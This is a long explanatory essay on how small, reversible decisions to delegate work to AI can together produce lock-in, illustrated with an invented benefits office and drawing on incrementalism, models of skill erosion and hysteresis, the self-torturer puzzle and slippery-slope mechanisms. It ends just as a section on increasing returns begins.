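# How small, reversible AI decisions can add up to lock-in

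## What does it mean for small, reversible AI decisions to add up to lock-in?

Lock-in is a state in which people who want to leave a technology or arrangement cannot, because leaving takes more money or coordination than they can manage. Economists use the idea to explain how a technology can stay dominant through increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Governments, firms and individuals adopt AI largely through delegation, handing a system a task or decision that a person did or could do. These delegations are often small and often reversible. The worry is that many of them together can produce a dependence that nobody chose or can undo. The most far-reaching version of this worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society through many small replacements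 by AI, without any sudden takeover.

Suppose a public office has forty caseworkers who decide claims for a disability benefit. In its first year with AI, a language model drafts letters, which caseworkers correct and sign. In the second year the model also checks files for missing documents and arithmetic errors. It does this well, so in the third year it proposes outcomes for simple claims, and a caseworker approves each one. By the fifth year caseworkers approve nearly every proposal unchanged, and the manager lets the system decide simple claims alone. Trainees used to learn the work on those claims, so the office skips one year's intake, then the next. Nobody loses a job, but people retire. In the ninth year the supplier triples its price, and the manager wants people to decide the claims again. The manager could have reversed any one of these decisions within a month of making it, but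 now only eleven caseworkers remain, all of them busy with appeals.

Parts of this sequence appear in real offices. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that AI will not replace the people who process claims, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). Democratic legislators still worried about staffing levels, and one of them, Nikki Budzinski, said that some employees report incorrect information from the claims technology. Neither report establishes lock-in, but the Agriculture Department's case suggests that the people who could check an AI system may leave because of budget cuts, without anyone deciding that the system should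 replace them.

### The safety claim of incrementalism

The standard defence of working as this office did comes from political science. Incrementalism means making policy in small steps and correcting each one in light of its results. Its classic statement is Charles Lindblom's essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). In a note to *Incrementalism*, an anniversary essay on Lindblom's, the editors of Public Administration Review call Lindblom's essay the most cited, reprinted and downloaded article in their journal's history.

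Lindblom argued that nobody knows enough about the social world to predict reliably what a policy will do, so a wise policy maker expects partial success and some unwanted effects. He thought small steps protect against "serious lasting mistakes" in four ways. First, the policy maker learns from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. Second, they never have to make a prediction beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step has to settle the problem for good. Third, they can test the predictions behind earlier steps as they take each new one. Fourth, they can often fix a past error fairly quickly, more quickly than if policy moved in distinct steps spaced far apart.

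AI developers reason in much the same way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around March 2025, describes moving forward in "incremental steps" with continuous measuring and testing, instead of working backward from imagined end states. The company releases systems one after another so that what it learns from the current one can help make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. His objection is about how much evidence should be needed to stop a step, and it leaves in place the assumption that the step can still be reversed once the evidence is in.

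Many complaints about incremental policy, like Brundage's, are about people using the method badly. They moved too fast, ignored the warnings or set the bar for stopping too high, and following the method more faithfully would help. Lock-in would be a flaw in the method itself, because it would happen even when people followed the method correctly. The manager of the benefits office took small steps, looked at the results of each and had decent grounds for the next. Three of Lindblom's four protections concern what a policy maker knows or needs to know, and all three may still be working in the ninth year, when the manager can say exactly what is wrong but lacks the remedy.

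This argues against a rule that is easy to draw from Lindblom's essay, that a step is safe to take whenever it could be undone. It does not quite contradict the essay itself, which makes a weaker claim. Lindblom wrote that the policy maker can "often" remedy an error, and he was comparing small steps with large ones, so a single case of lock-in would not refute the comparison.

### Undoing a step and undoing a sequence

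"Reversible" can mean two things. Step reversibility means that people can undo a single decision with acceptable effort soon after making it. Sequence reversibility means that they can later undo the accumulated result of many decisions with acceptable effort. The benefits office had step reversibility for every decision but ended up without sequence reversibility.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models the difference mathematically. Each person in a simulated population works either unaided, earning according to skill, or with AI, earning a fixed amount. Working unaided raises skill towards a maximum of 1, while relying on AI lets it decay towards 0. People occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen peer and tend to adopt the higher earner's way of working. They also sometimes switch at random.

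Lambiotte starts with a population that works mostly unaided while AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. The value then rises to 1.2 for a limited time, as it might during a period of low prices, and drops back to 0.6. If people reconsider about once a week, the population returns to working mostly unaided after a 15-week boost in all 20 simulated runs, but stays with AI in every run after a 17-week boost. Nobody takes a large step in those two extra weeks. Adopting AI takes these people no effort, but returning means rebuilding lost skill, which gets harder the longer they have relied on AI. The population would drift back by itself only if the value of AI-assisted work fell to about 0.48, well below where it started.

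Lambiotte has not calibrated the model against data, and the people in it consider only what their peers earn today, not what they themselves would earn after switching. The result therefore shows that reversible steps and a locked-in outcome can occur together, but not how often they do.

An organisation has vendor lock-in when it cannot replace one supplier's AI with another's at acceptable cost, and function lock-in when it cannot perform a task without any AI at acceptable cost. Official policy has mostly addressed vendor lock-in. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to write contract terms that reduce the risk that switching vendors becomes "cost-prohibitive". The terms it lists cover transfer of the vendor's knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced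 under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing.

Those terms would all have helped the benefits office change suppliers when the price tripled, but they would not have given it any caseworkers. The office also needed fallback capacity, which is the people, skills, records and equipment required to carry on without the AI system. An office can have ten suppliers competing for its business and still have no fallback capacity. The reverse also happens, when an office keeps skilled staff but has stored its data in a format that only one supplier's system can read.

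*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" differently, to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which can arise when people and AI systems keep learning from one another. Vendor and function lock-in concern what an organisation can still do rather than what a population thinks.

### By whom, at what cost, how fast, and back to what

Calling a decision reversible means little without further detail. Planners of underground repositories for radioactive waste have had to face this because they build in stages over decades, and the public wants to know whether a later generation could change its mind. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), the result of a four-year project with 15 countries, describes burying waste as always reversible in principle. Even long after the containers have failed, a determined society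 with enough money and technology could dig the material up. By that standard almost anything counts as reversible, so the claim needs four details before anyone can test it.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends partly on who would have to reverse it. The agency says retrieving the waste depends on a later society having both the means and the will to dig it up. Bergen, in an analysis of the same repositories, asks whether an authorised body would reasonably be able to switch to an alternative if problems arose. The people who can take one step may not be the people who can undo the whole sequence. The office manager could stop the trainee intake without help, but needs a ministry's money to rebuild the staff.

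The agency's standard is that reversing a decision should take reasonable effort if people decide they need to, though it need not be painless. Somebody has to decide how much effort is reasonable, preferably before a reversal is needed. The agency advises agreeing in advance on the criteria for going back.

Whether a decision can be reversed in practice depends on how long reversal remains possible and how long it takes once begun. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that flexibility shrinks as a project advances. Even when reversal is still possible, it may take too long to help. An office that needs two years to train caseworkers cannot rely on that training to pay claims due this month.

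In the agency's definition, reversal can mean changing direction or, more rarely, restoring the situation that existed before. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to require that vendors return to a previous version of an AI system if a new one falls short. This safeguard helps, but it doesn't restore an office's ability to work without AI. Bergen counts a technology as reversible only if people can both stop it and undo its undesirable outcomes. If the benefits office had wrongly refused claims for four years, switching the system off would not pay the people it had turned away.

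Applied to the invented office, the four details separate two decisions that a manager might describe with the same word:

| | Switching off the drafting tool in its second month | Giving simple claims back to people in the ninth year |
|---|---|---|
| By whom | The manager | The manager, the ministry that sets the budget, and recruits willing to take the job |
| At what cost | Some extra hours of typing | Pay and training for about thirty caseworkers, and a backlog |
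| How fast | The same day | Two years or more |
| Back to what | The old way of writing letters | A new staff with few experienced colleagues to learn from |

### Lock-in, persistence and harm

Whether an AI system is locked in depends on what would happen if people tried to stop using it. People may keep a system for twenty years because it works and they like it, while still being able to drop it. Lock-in can also go unnoticed for as long as nobody tries to leave, so attempts to withdraw a system are much better evidence of it than usage figures alone.

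Lock-in is also narrower than path dependence, which means that today's options and outcomes depend on the order of earlier choices. Those choices may shape what an office can do next without preventing it from changing course. Lock-in also doesn't prove that a technology is the best one available. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance arrangements.

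Lock-in need not be harmful, although some writers make harm part of the definition. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for a state in which people's individually sensible decisions to delegate to AI together degrade shared standards of knowledge. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. This is a useful account of one bad outcome, but if lock-in is bad by definition, nobody can ask whether a particular case is good, and some cases plainly are. Bergen explains that planners intend the final closure of a waste repository to be permanent so that safety does not depend on later generations keeping watch. The closure is hard to reverse as a by-product of that protection.

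The same could be true of an AI system that decides claims more accurately than caseworkers did. Lock-in removes the office's ability to correct a mistake, and how much that matters depends on how likely a mistake is and how much damage it would do.

### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the claim can take a form that evidence can bear on.

1. People delegate work to AI in small steps, and each step has step reversibility: whoever takes it could undo it soon afterwards at acceptable cost.
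2. They approve each step by looking at its own results and at whether they could undo that step.
3. Some steps use up fallback capacity or make later steps depend on earlier ones, so that the cost of undoing the whole sequence rises even when no single step adds much to it.
4. That cost can pass what those who want to leave can pay or organise before anyone has reason, under the test in premise 2, to stop.
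5. Therefore a sequence of steps, each of them reversible and each properly reviewed, can end in lock-in.
6. Incrementalism promises safety because errors remain correctable. Therefore people can follow it correctly and still lose what it promises.

If "can" in premise 5 means only that lock-in is possible, the claim needs little more than a consistent model such as Lambiotte's. To serve as a warning about AI policy, it needs evidence that fallback capacity actually declines and that organisations that try to leave are unable to.

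A defender of incrementalism can raise two good objections. The first is that some steps may not have been reversible. Perhaps the office made one large, irreversible decision, to give up training caseworkers, and recorded it as a series of small ones. But skipping a single intake was reversible, since the office could have recruited again the following spring, and the manager never decided on more than one year at a time. The second objection is that a careful incrementalist would have counted the loss of trainees among the results of automating simple claims, and would have stopped in year five. If competent review already includes this, the office misapplied the method and the flaw is not in the method itself. But if such a review requires judging each step by how it affects the difficulty of undoing all the others, the defender has added a test that Lindblom's four protections do not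 contain.

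## If every step can be undone, why can the whole sequence not be?

If the benefits office could undo each of its decisions, it seems that it could undo all of them, from the latest back to the first. This reverse-order objection is the strongest reply to the claim that reversible steps can end in lock-in. Software engineers have long relied on this method. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database job into short operations and running compensating operations if the job stops halfway. Builders of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, have adopted the idea. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes keeping the compensating operations in a stack and running the most recent one first after a failure.

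The whole sequence can be undone if the cost of undoing each step stays fixed. Suppose each step costs 1 to undo and undoing it is worth 2. Then undoing ten steps costs 10 and is worth 20, and an office that took one step a year can go back at the same pace, even if it can undo only one a year. But the cost may not stay fixed. Undoing the tenth step restores the arrangement that existed just after the ninth, but by then the ninth step has been in place longer and may cost more to undo.

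*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts a software agent's actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. Some can be exactly reversed. Others can only be compensated for, as when a ticket is cancelled for a fee. The rest are irreversible, because compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Each action belongs to one class, known before the agent starts, which is reasonable for jobs that last minutes or hours. Over ten years, however, compensating for an action can become prohibitively expensive, making it irreversible even though nobody has done anything new.

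Employers do undo individual AI decisions, often quickly. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 34% of Canadian employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption have since restored those positions or very similar ones, according to HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* In a survey by the company Careerminds, 52.1% of human resources leaders said their organisations rehired for eliminated roles within six months, and only 2.1% waited more than a year, as People Matters reported. Few could have waited that long, because the survey covered only leaders who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, according to Innovative Human Capital. Nearly a third also said bringing roles back cost more than cutting them had saved, according to The HR Digest's *A Rehiring Crisis Has Hit Some Businesses*. These surveys support the premise that single steps can be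 reversed soon afterwards, though not always cheaply. They contain almost nothing about reversal after several years.

### Ten functions, one a year

Suppose a city administration delegates ten functions to AI, one a year. Taking a function back immediately costs 1, and the cost grows by 30% a year as staff leave and procedures go out of date. Having a function back is worth 2. Just after the *n*th function is delegated, taking all *n* back costs 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3.

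| Functions delegated | Cost of taking all back if costs stay fixed | Cost of taking all back at 30% growth | Worth of having all back | Functions no longer worth recovering at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.8 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 23.9 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 42.6 | 20 | 7 |

Every delegation passes its test because reversing it in the year the city makes it would cost 1 and be worth 2. But each function is worth taking back for only about two years and eight months. After the tenth step, the city can sensibly take back the three newest functions, but taking back any of the other seven would cost more than it is worth.

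The tenth step raises the total reversal cost from 32.0 to 42.6. The tenth function adds only 1 of that increase, and the other 9.6 comes from the first nine functions becoming harder to reverse as they age another year. A reviewer who records a reversal cost of 1 for the tenth step is therefore correct. Refusing that step would have lowered the total by only 1, and even if the city delegates nothing more after the tenth step, the total reaches 55.4 a year later.

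The result depends heavily on the invented growth rate. At 8% a year or less, all ten functions are still worth recovering after the tenth step. Real costs also can't grow without limit, because the city could always build a function from scratch. If that costs less than 2, no function ever becomes too expensive to recover. Whether a real organisation resembles the example therefore depends on how fast its reversal costs grow and where they level off.

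Rising costs also make reverse order the most expensive order. Suppose the city can take back only one function a year. If it starts with the newest, the oldest waits another nine years and costs 112 to take back, and all ten together cost about 274. If it starts with the oldest, each function is nine years old when its turn comes and costs 10.6, for a total of about 106. Reverse order, which engineers use for short jobs, therefore costs more than twice as much as the opposite order, though both totals far exceed the 20 that the functions are worth.

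### Dependent steps, lost alternatives and other people

An organisation may not be able to undo its oldest step first, even if that would be easier, because later steps often build on earlier ones. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, requires a system to undo steps according to their dependencies, not just their dates, so it must undo everything that relies on a step before the step itself. An organisation whose oldest delegation supports all the others must therefore undo that one last, and it keeps getting harder to reverse in the meantime.

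Dependence also makes an early mistake hard to correct, even when nothing ages. *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment* (Moser and Smaldino, 2022) describes William Wimsatt's thought experiment about a combination lock with ten wheels, in which changing any wheel changes the correct setting of every wheel to its right. Changing the last wheel affects no others, but anyone who changes the first must find the other nine settings again, which can take 90 trials if each wheel has ten positions. Similarly, an office that regrets only its first delegation may have to reopen nine later ones that it is happy with.

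Moser and Smaldino borrow the idea from developmental biology and acknowledge that organisations might not work this way. Software is a more direct case. panthema's *Vibe Coding QWERTY and US Healthcare* (2026) argues that AI makes new code easy to write but helps much less with changing existing code, because each part of a program depends on others. This is a programmer's argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that an organisation cannot count on better AI to untangle what earlier AI helped build.

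Sometimes the old way of working disappears, and returning to it becomes much harder. Martin's *Evaluating Hidden Costs of Technological Change* calls the supports through which people or organisations acquire a capability "scaffolds". When a technology displaces a scaffold, people who learned from it come to rely on the technology, and those who would have learned from it never gain the capability. The simple claims in the benefits office were a scaffold for trainees. A training route like this can close even while every experienced caseworker remains excellent, and whether reliance on AI erodes skills is a separate empirical question.

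*Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* describes business assets that behave similarly. A firm entering a market invests in advertising and dealerships, and this investment quickly becomes worthless if the firm stops using it. Firms put off leaving until they can no longer bear their losses, because they know they would have to pay for everything again if they came back. Fallback capacity can perish in the same way, but an office that has handed over its work may not notice, because it sees no loss while the capacity goes unused.

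Finally, different people may have taken the steps. Engineers already face a small version of this problem with AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents work at once and their actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Among people, coordination may require money as well as agreement. In Hila's formula, the benefit of using AI includes a term that grows with the number of other users. A person who stops alone gives up that benefit and does almost nothing to restore the shared standards that everyone's delegation has lowered.

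Lambiotte works out when one person who gives up AI can lead the rest of the population to do the same. An expert earns 1, but someone returning from long use of AI has almost no skill and may go back to AI before regaining enough skill for others to copy them. With Lambiotte's standard settings and no random switching, their example spreads only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32. At a value of 0.5, the population stays with AI, even though everyone could eventually earn twice as much by relearning the work. The obstacle in this model is partly short-sightedness, since a patient person could relearn alone and be better off. The office manager faces a harder problem, because only the ministry can grant the budget, however patient the manager is.

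### Why removing the cause does not remove the effect

Hysteresis arises when the conditions that reverse a change differ from those that start it. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) defines it as "permanent effects of temporary shifts". The standard model comes from Dixit's earlier paper, *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm can enter a market by paying a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving. The market price moves unpredictably, and the firm decides at each moment whether to enter, leave or stay as it is.

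The same mathematics can describe an office that chooses between a human team and an AI system. Suppose the team costs 1 more per year than the AI, and its work is worth *P* more per year, where *P* drifts up and down by about 10% in a typical year. Disbanding the team is free, but rebuilding it costs 4. The interest rate is 2.5%. If the office expected *P* to stay at its current level forever, it would disband the team when *P* fell below 1.00 and rebuild it when *P* rose above 1.10, which covers the team's extra cost of 1 plus 0.10 in yearly interest on the rebuilding cost.

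Uncertainty pushes these thresholds much further apart. In Dixit's model, the office disbands the team only when *P* falls below about 0.77 and rebuilds it only when *P* rises above about 1.47. Rebuilding at 1.2 would be worthwhile if *P* stayed there, but *P* might fall again and waste the 4 spent on rebuilding, so the office waits. Between the two thresholds, the office keeps the team if it has one and goes without if it doesn't.

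Now suppose *P* starts at 1.2 and the office has its team. A cheap and capable AI system brings *P* down to 0.7, and the office disbands the team. Then the supplier raises its price and *P* returns to 1.2, but the office no longer has the team.

Even a small rebuilding cost produces a noticeable gap between the thresholds. Cutting the cost a hundredfold, from 4 to 0.04, narrows the gap only about fivefold, from 0.70 to about 0.13. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that, for a broad class of such models, the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow. An office whose rebuilding cost rises every year would therefore need an ever larger change in circumstances before it went back. The same paper finds that longer-lasting shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave, so a permanent price rise is more likely than a temporary one to bring the team back.

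Dixit's model fits some familiar behaviour. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making losses. Optimism or stubbornness could also explain this behaviour, so it does not prove that firms reason as the model assumes.

Hysteresis also appears in models where nobody looks ahead. In Lambiotte's model, a population of experts adopts AI when the value of AI-assisted work rises above 1, but returns to unassisted work only when that value falls below about 0.32. Without skill erosion, both changes would happen at 1. The return threshold depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, while how quickly they lose it affects how long a temporary advantage must last to trap them. Random switching brings the thresholds closer together, to about 0.82 and 0.48,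 because some people keep switching and others can copy them.

A population that seems trapped may only be recovering slowly. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) distinguishes the two cases in a model of people's capacity to adapt. If heavy AI use pushes this capacity below a certain level, the capacity keeps falling towards zero even after AI use returns to where it started. Recovery then requires either direct investment in people's abilities or a temporary change in conditions. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds a similar pair of thresholds but notes that in a finite population, chance fluctuations can set off a change before conditions reach either one, so a trapped population may still escape.

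Hysteresis is a weaker condition than lock-in. At a *P* of 1.2, the office may be able to pay 4 for a new team but decide that it isn't worth the risk. It is locked in only if it wants the team back and cannot find the money or the people. An arrangement can also persist without hysteresis or lock-in. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives an "irreversibility of automation" on the assumption that switching costs are negligible. In that model, organisations keep the AI because its risk-adjusted cost remains lower, and they would go back to using people if people became more skilled or the AI became riskier.

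The office in Dixit's model also knows from the start that rebuilding its team would cost 4, so it keeps the team until *P* falls to 0.77, even though the team costs more than it is worth once *P* drops below 1.00. A manager who assumes that disbanding is free to reverse, because the same people could come back next month, lets the team go at 1.00. By the time conditions improve, those people may have found other jobs, and the manager then has to pay the rebuilding cost of 4 that he or she had ignored.

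## Why do sensible decision makers not stop in time?

The manager who disbands the team too early doesn't know how much it would cost to rebuild. Better forecasts would prevent that mistake, but several well-known explanations of why people go too far don't depend on ignorance.

### Small choices and a question nobody asks

In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway could not earn enough to continue, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* tells the story and quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who in 1966 called this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions". Travellers only ever decided how to make the next trip, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the service to survive.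 Kahn argued that a hundred customers can each make small choices that together bring about a large outcome they would have voted against.

Travellers needed a way to decide and pay together. Better information would not have kept the line open, because a traveller who knew that it was about to close would also have known that one more ticket could not save it. Travellers' dismay at the closure doesn't prove that they would have paid enough to prevent it, since people can regret losing a railway they seldom used.

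People who deal with the benefits office could lose its telephone line in the same way. They ask the chatbot simple questions because it answers at once, but they count on being able to phone a person when something goes badly wrong. The office sees only that fewer people are calling, so it might close the line.

### The self-torturer

The harm in Ithaca came from many people's choices, but in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man harmed only by his own. He wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try every setting before the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one setting for $10,000.

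He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

One of the rules in Quinn's puzzle, as reprinted in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), is that the self-torturer "may never retreat". If he could turn the dial back, he could go too far and then return. The puzzle therefore explains only why someone fails to stop, since the rule already prevents him from returning. In a sequence of AI decisions, the increasing difficulty of reversal would have to take the place of that rule.

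The usual advice to the self-torturer is to choose a stopping point in advance. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes Erik Carlson's method for choosing one. The self-torturer compares settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50 and 100. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on the list, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. The benefits office could similarly compare year nine with year zero instead of with year eight.

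The trouble starts when he reaches 300, because moving to 301 still pays $10,000 and feels the same. Quinn answered that a reasonable plan remains binding unless new facts come to light. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, argued that people should not abandon a plan if they can foresee regretting that choice. White objects that these answers only explain what a man with a plan does wrong. Someone who drifts to 1,000 without ever making a plan has plainly gone wrong too, even though he has broken no rule about keeping plans.

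Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the mistake lies in the whole series of steps, and that no single step has to be irrational. They compare it to surfing the web instead of writing a memo, where no single second makes the memo late but enough of them together will. White replies that their account doesn't tell the man how to decide in any particular week, and instead proposes that the man may take a step only if it would have fitted a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made such a plan.

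White's rule applies only to people who could have foreseen their situation well enough to plan for it. An office that buys a drafting tool may have no idea what AI will be able to do six years later. It could still make a loose plan, such as always keeping at least twenty-five caseworkers, because that doesn't depend on what the software can do.

### Does the self-torturer lack information?

Quinn's man knows everything relevant about his situation, so on Quinn's account more information would not help him. Defenders of standard choice theory disagree, and *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) sets out their reply. Each further $10,000 is worth less to him as he gets richer, while each further bit of pain is as bad as the last. So at some setting the pain of the next step must start to outweigh the money, even if he cannot feel it. On this view, he is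 wrong to think that every step is worth taking, and in principle an exact enough measurement would show him where to stop.

Budolfson doubts that anyone could measure that in advance, because nobody at setting 0 knows what it is like to live for years with so much pain and so much money. The practical advice is to keep going until the best point has clearly passed, and then stop. This is very close to Lindblom's incrementalism. It suits the self-torturer fairly well, since he can sample the higher settings every week and overshooting by a few does him little harm. The benefits office cannot sample later stages in this way, and overshooting could do it far more harm.

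Sometimes people know where to stop but still put it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes to save, prefers a small treat first. An immediate reward can outweigh a larger, later one. A manager might likewise plan every year to resume the trainee intake the next year. Facts about retirement or staffing would not solve this, because both people already accept them. It helps more to make a commitment with a penalty for breaking it, such as joining a savings scheme that charges for early withdrawal.

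The self-torturer's problem can also arise in a group whose members all want the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to a community that values both its health and the luxuries that pollute its surroundings. One more month of luxury makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, but decades of it cause noticeable harm.

### How one step makes the next likelier

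Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, argues that being able to stop now doesn't guarantee that we can stop later, because the "we" may be different people. This is a reply to those who dismiss warnings about a runaway sequence by saying that we can always stop later. Volokh, a law professor, calls something a slippery slope whenever a decision that you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make one that you oppose. Volokh argues that such slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time and would all prefer a compromise to the extreme they like least. Real voters often don't meet these conditions, and Volokh describes several ways one step can then lead to another.

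**One step can make the next cheaper.** In an electorate invented by Volokh, 20% want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each group that wants cameras thinks they are too expensive. Cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and adding face recognition passes with 60%.

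With foresight, the 14% who voted for plain cameras but oppose face recognition could have blocked both by voting no, but they would then have had no cameras at all. Removing the cameras later is also hard, because some voters who would have preferred not to buy them now want to get as much use out of them as possible and no longer support it.

Adopting one policy can change people's attitudes toward the next. Few people have time to study a policy, so many reasonably take its existence as a sign that experts found it sound. If a ministry lets AI decide simple benefit claims, voters may assume that somebody has checked the system thoroughly, and accept AI decisions on disputed claims as well. Good evidence about the system's errors could correct that assumption if voters can easily find and understand the evidence.

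Information does less to counter the appeal of a middle option. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the subjects judged a mid-priced camera a better deal than a cheap one. When researchers added an expensive third model, subjects preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Once AI decides the simple claims, giving it the moderately difficult ones may look like a sensible compromise between stopping there and handing over everything.

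**Tolerance of small changes.** It is often rational to ignore a minor proposal, because forming an opinion takes more effort than the proposal seems to merit. Volokh adds that journalists are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first. A city council might debate its first AI system for an evening and later approve a seventh extension without discussion. A one-page list of everything the city has delegated so far might help, whereas a longer report on the extension would not, since councillors have good reason not to read it. Even with the list, some councillors would keep quiet for fear of looking petty or extreme.

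**Shifted political power.** A decision can also change how many people are on each side. In another of Volokh's invented examples, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 47.5% of the vote. A milder law then discourages new buyers, and the share of gun owners gradually falls to 40%. The ban now wins with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

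Something similar could happen in the benefits office. Caseworkers are most likely to oppose further delegation, but their union shrinks as they retire and are not replaced. Meanwhile, the supplier has more revenue to protect and more money to spend on lobbying. Everyone involved may already understand this, in which case explaining it to them would not stop it. A warning is useful mainly at the start, while there are still enough caseworkers to act on it.

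These voting figures are all hypothetical, and Volokh acknowledges that a first step can sometimes make the next one less likely. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* objects more basically that if people are bad at sticking to distinctions, as these arguments assume, they will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. By the same reasoning, they should not use such arguments at all. This is a fair reply to vague warnings about where AI might lead. It is weaker against a claim that specifies the mechanism and who would change sides, because a survey or a later vote can show that claim to be wrong.

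### When stopping alone costs more than going on

A firm may see where a series of decisions leads and still lose if it alone stops. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which firms replace workers with AI, and the displaced workers then spend less on the industry's products. In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating a task saves the firm 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere, which leaves a loss of 70. Because the worker used to spend half of all income on the industry's products, each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35.

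When one of ten equal firms in a market automates a task, it loses only 3.5 in sales, while its rivals together lose 31.5. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a firm acting alone continues until the added difficulty costs 66.5 per task. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop when it cost 35, having automated only about half as much. A firm that holds back by itself gives up its own savings and still loses 3.5 in sales for every task a rival automates.

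Every firm in this model foresees the result, so better information would not change their decisions. A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would gain by breaking it. Competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would avoid it because it bears the whole loss in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the firms' incentives.

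The model shows why firms would automate too much, but they choose only once in it, so it cannot show whether they could go back. It also assumes the fall in spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block as a sign that firms are heading towards too much automation. Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". This is consistent with a race between competitors, but also with a simpler explanation, that each company finds AI cheaper and would have made the same cuts without rivals.

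Hila is more hopeful about talking, at least when the problem is that people stop checking what AI produces. In a small team with a shared goal, openly discussing how to use AI can create obligations that members feel bound by. In a large population, talking is not enough, and institutions have to set the rules.

However, people sometimes hold back from delegating even when it would benefit them. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants could ask an AI for advice, have it coach them, or let it negotiate for them. The same underlying model produced better results when it negotiated for them, and the other parties gained too. Many participants still held back, apparently because they disliked giving up control. That reluctance could slow a sequence of delegations, but the participants were deciding whether to give up their own control, whereas in the benefits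 office the manager decides whether the caseworkers give up theirs.

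## How do increasing returns lock in one technology?

In the cases so far, going back was hard because an organisation had lost something of its own, such as staff or skill. Going back can also be hard because of what everyone else has chosen. Under increasing returns, an option gains value as others adopt it, so even someone who has lost nothing can find it impractical to switch to the alternative. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how this happens with a model first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Economists had generally held that markets choose the best technology. According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the 1989 article made that claim conditional and has been cited more than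 13,000 times.

### Where increasing returns come from

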